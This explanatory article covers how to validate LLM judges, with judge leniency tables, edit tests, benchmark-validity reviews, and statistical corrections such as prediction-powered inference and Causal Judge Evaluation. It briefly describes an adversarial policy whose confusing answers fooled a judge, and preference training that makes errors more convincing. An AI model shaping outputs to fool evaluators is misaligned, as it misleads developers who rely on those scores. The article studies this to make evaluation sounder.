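The judge scores B 8.5 points above A, although B is 10 points less accurate. The judge's verdicts are still correct on 82% of all the answers and correlate at 0.59 with the truth. If the judge passes 20% of A's wrong answers, it ranks B above A whenever it passes more than about 39% of B's. Such a difference in how often wrong answers pass could arise if B's developer had trained it on human preferences, since that training can make errors more convincing.

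Data from Valjakka and colleagues contain a real case. Their annotator checked 300 answers from each of three models, and one of the judges they tested was Llama-3-8B. These are its results with the factual prompt, which instructs the judge to flag only contradictions and false details:

| Model that wrote the answers | Bad answers, by hand | Bad answers, by the judge | Share of bad answers that the judge accepted |
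|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 22.3% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 20.7% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 12.7% | 76% |

The judge, Llama-3-8B, reversed the order of the three models. It ranked Mistral best by a clear margin, although Mistral had the most bad answers. The gap it found between the other two models is too small to mean much, and Llama was grading its own answers. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, and it matched the annotator on only 68% of the 900 answers. With the same prompt, the three GPT judges and Claude Opus 4.7 all ranked the models correctly.

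### Edits, subgroups and new models

A developer can detect this kind of leniency before relying on a ranking. One way is to edit an output so that only one thing changes, as researchers did with the consistency checkers. For the court example, the edits might be:

| Edit to "The court upheld the ban on Tuesday" | Effect on a good faithfulness score | Effect on a good factuality score |
|---|---|---|
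| Change "upheld" to "lifted" | Falls | Falls |
| Reword it as "On Tuesday, judges kept the prohibition in place" | None | None |
| Add the correct vote count, which the article lacks | Falls | None |

The last edit shows which of the two properties a score measures. Valjakka and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse. They took answers that a judge had graded by the faithfulness rule and removed the elaborations, meaning details beyond the core answer. The share of good answers that the judge flagged as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. (The paper calls these false positives, the reverse of the usage here.)

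These percentages fit a sample of 138 good answers, of which the judge flagged 73 before the edit and 32 afterwards. It stopped flagging 45 and began flagging 4, a difference too large to be chance. The elaborations therefore seem to have caused more than half of the false alarms. Removing them also shortens the answers, however, so the drop could also come from the judge penalizing length. A control edit that cut words without removing any claims would help to separate the two explanations.

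Breaking results down by subgroup requires no new outputs, only labels on enough outputs in each group. The groups might be topics, languages, answer lengths or the models that wrote the answers. Valjakka and colleagues' counts give these shares of good answers that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged:

| Model that wrote the answers | Faithfulness prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 37% | 6% |
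| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 22% |

Mistral tended to write longer answers, which probably contained more of the elaborations that the faithfulness prompt penalises. GPT-5-mini ranked the three models correctly with this prompt, but it widened the gap between Gemma and Mistral from 13 percentage points to 32. A developer who had validated the judge only on Gemma's answers would not have expected the wider gap.

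For the same reason, a judge that worked on last year's models needs another test on this year's, and on any model that has since trained on the judge's scores. Judges can also be unreliable when grading their own outputs. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report that when GPT-4o-mini graded its own Python programs, calibrated scores overrated them by 6.5 points out of 100.

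### Checking the labels

These tests assume the labels are right. Labels from another automatic method, such as the ROUGE labels for hallucination detectors, may follow a different definition from the one the researchers intend. Valjakka and colleagues tried an entailment model as a labeller, with the short reference answer as its source, and it flagged 155 of Llama's 166 good answers. A reference such as "Paris" can't support a full sentence about Paris, so the model was correctly applying the faithfulness rule, but to a benchmark meant to measure factual errors.

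They also checked whether the factual prompt worked better only because it was longer and more structured. Giving GPT-5-mini a structured version of the faithfulness prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a terse version of the factual prompt did no worse than the full one, so the improvement came from the rule rather than the level of detail. A benchmark's developers could easily add a sentence explaining that information missing from the reference isn't necessarily false.

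To check the human labels, a second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. With the factual prompt, the best judges (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) had kappas of 0.76 to 0.78 on the answers by Llama and Gemma, well within the margin of error for the human figure (0.73 to 0.88). For these judges, the paper goes too far in concluding that automatic methods agreed with the annotator substantially less than another person did. They did worse on Mistral's answers, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.71. The main results use only the first annotator's labels, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be the annotator's.

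Labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Many benchmarks for research reports compare their scores with experts' overall preferences. Hwang and colleagues also had experts rate specific qualities, using 20 questions close to the experts' own fields. The judge's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.00 with the experts' overall preferences but 0.49 with their coverage ratings. A developer who had only the preferences might have discarded a reasonably good measure. For citations, having the judge and the experts assess the same claims raised agreement to 69% for recall and 75% for precision.

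Two experts gave the same overall preference between two reports only 55.0% of the time, counting a tie as a separate verdict, and the judge matched an expert 51.6% of the time. Many of the experts' disagreements involved a tie. The paper reports that half credit for these cases would raise the experts' agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit on all of the remaining 45% would raise it to at most 77.5%. The experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims.

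The judge's overall score correlated less with the experts' combined ratings when the experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately (0.33) than when the questions were merely close to their fields (0.42). Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. These figures come from only 75 and 60 pairs of reports, and the two sets differed in their questions and in one of the systems, so something other than expertise could explain the difference.

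### What benchmarks report about their validity

Few benchmarks come with all of these checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
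| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% measured something with a contested definition, such as harmlessness. The reviewers also accepted weak evidence of validity, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want, so the share of benchmarks with convincing evidence is presumably well below 53.4%.

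The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most articles had only one main reviewer. Agreement between reviewers was moderate on 46 articles that the team reviewed twice (average kappa 0.52). The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16.0% for statistical testing.

The review makes eight recommendations: define the property, measure only that property, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for the possibility that models have seen the questions, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. One example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that its developers present as a test of reasoning. It also tests reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models do markedly worse on similar new problems, which suggests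 that they had seen some of the originals. According to the review, GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but less clearly so as a test of logical reasoning.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain how psychologists approach the same problem. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion validity** means that a score predicts an outcome that matters. A model's accuracy on exam-style diagnosis questions should predict its accuracy on similar cases in real patient records.
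- **Content validity** means that the items cover the whole property. One study found that a common depression questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria, partly covered two, and left out agitation.
- **Construct validity**, in its original, narrower sense, means that differences in scores come from the property itself and not from something else, such as model size.

A faithfulness benchmark that included only contradictions like Output A would lack content validity because it would miss additions like Output C, no matter how well its scores matched its labels. In medicine, 60% of the 100 most cited papers on language models used benchmarks based on exams. Researchers have studied for decades how well such exams predict doctors' performance, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for models.

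### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, some algebra can recover a system's true success rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, review this method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the earlier formula y = T·x + F·(1 − x) for x:

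x = (y − F) / (T − F)

T is the judge's sensitivity, the share of good outputs that it passes. Its specificity, the share of bad outputs that it rejects, is 1 − F. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of a system's answers. Then F is 0.40, and the true rate is

x = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73

The calculation assumes that T and F are the same for the new answers as for the labelled answers used to estimate them. This assumption fails when answers from systems A and B are pooled. The pooled false positive rate is 43%, and correcting both scores with it changes A's from 72.5% to 57% and B's from 81% to 73%. B still wrongly ranks above A, and the gap between them nearly doubles. Using each system's own error rates gives the correct scores of 70% for A and 60% for B. A developer who compares systems this way therefore needs labelled answers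 from each of them.

Dividing by T − F also magnifies uncertainty about the error rates. Suppose the 80% comes from 10,000 answers and the error rates come from another 200 with human labels. Only about 55 of the 200 would be bad, so the estimate of F would be rough. By Chen and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 65% to 81%. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would narrow the interval from about eight points either side to about six.

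### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data differently. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled items, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = judge's average on all the unlabelled items − average of (judge − human) on the labelled items

If the judge's average is 0.80 on 10,000 items, and human labels average 0.08 below the judge on another 200, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The developer doesn't need to know the two error rates separately. For example, the judge might have passed 23 bad answers among the 200 and rejected 7 good ones, which gives 16 too many passes, or 0.08 of the 200.

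The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores) / 10,000 + (variance of judge − human) / 200

The first part is tiny. With 23 and 7 mistakes, the 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 from the human labels alone. In this example, adding 10,000 judge scores narrows the interval only about as much as adding 75 human labels would. A more accurate judge, one that passed 16 bad answers and rejected no good ones, would have had the same effect as adding more than 300 labels.

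Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refinement of prediction-powered inference gives the judge's scores a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which is the basic method. With yes-or-no labels and the best weight, no other method can be more precise in large samples without further assumptions.

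Prediction-powered inference depends on the labelled items being a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, as before, but the developer picks difficult cases for labelling, and half of them are bad. The average difference between judge and human would then be 0.175 instead of 0.073, and the estimate would be 62.5% instead of 73%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 73%, as long as the judge's error rates on the difficult cases matched its error rates on all the outputs.

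Both methods correct an average, not individual verdicts, so a developer still can't tell which of the 10,000 answers the judge got wrong.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan developed a related method for scores on a continuous scale, which they call Causal Judge Evaluation. They use "policy" for a system in a particular configuration and "oracle" for the expensive measure that serves as the gold label. The recommended version works as follows:

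1. A cheap judge scores every answer, and the oracle scores a small random share of one policy's answers.
2. The developer fits a curve that converts the judge's scores into predicted oracle scores. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises, and it can also take the length of the answer into account.
3. The curve converts the judge's scores for all the policies, with a correction for any average error on the oracle-scored answers. Repeating the fit on resampled data shows how uncertain the result is.
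4. For each new policy, the oracle scores a further 50 to 200 answers as an audit. If the predictions are too high or too low on average, the developer fits a new curve or doesn't report a score for that policy.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an adversarial policy made to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the oracle.

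| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, on a 100-point scale | 8.3 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| 95% intervals that contained the oracle's average | 0% | About 95% |
| Pairs of policies in the correct order | 90.9% | 91.8%, or 94.4% using length |

About 95% of 95% intervals should contain the true value, a share called coverage. The raw scores never achieved this because their estimates were off by about eight points, while the intervals, based on thousands of answers, extended less than one point either side. Adding more answers would narrow the intervals without correcting the estimates. The raw scores still ordered nine in ten pairs correctly, so a developer who only wanted a ranking would have gained little from calibration in this test.

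The adversarial policy failed its audit, while the other three new policies passed. The calibrated scores overrated the adversarial policy's answers by 31 points on average, because the calibration curve was based on ordinary answers and the judge scored this policy's answers much too high. The 95% coverage figure excludes the adversarial policy, so it applies only when the calibration holds for the new policy.

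Landesberg and Narayan add that the adversarial policy still ranked last, with a "corrected" score of 0.48 compared with about 0.75 for the others. The 0.48 is probably its score before subtracting the 0.31. If the 0.31 had already been subtracted, its calibrated score would have been 0.79, and it would have ranked first.

Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. If predictions for single answers are typically off by 20 points, an audit of 50 answers will usually miss an average bias of 5 points, a bias that could easily exceed the difference between two good systems. The audit also checks only the average, so a judge that overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10 could pass if the policy wrote equal numbers of each. Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate audits for subgroups where fairness matters, and repeated audits over time in case the judge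 or the system changes.

Evaluating all five policies cost $55 with oracle scores for every answer and $4.05 with calibration on oracle scores for 5% of one policy's answers. The $4.05 excludes the audits. Auditing four policies with 50 to 200 answers each, at the same price per score, would reduce the saving from about 14-fold to between 9- and 12-fold.

In a separate test on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Both methods had coverage of at least 95%, but Landesberg and Narayan's intervals were nine times narrower, partly because their method kept the judge's full score instead of reducing it to yes or no. The Rogan–Gladen correction did better when the labelled pairs had a different balance of outcomes from the rest. Its bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the bias of their method reached 14.

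The "true" values in the main test are GPT-5's scores, so the 95% coverage is for GPT-5's average score. Landesberg and Narayan expect real users to choose human raters or business results as the oracle, and they explicitly assume that the oracle reflects what people care about, which their audit can't test. If GPT-5 and the cheaper judge both gave high scores to "On Tuesday the court lifted the ban", the audit would find no problem. The two models come from the same company and may favor some of the same answers, which would make calibration look easier than it would be with human labels. Having people check a few hundred of the same answers for errors would show how well GPT-5's scores track accuracy.
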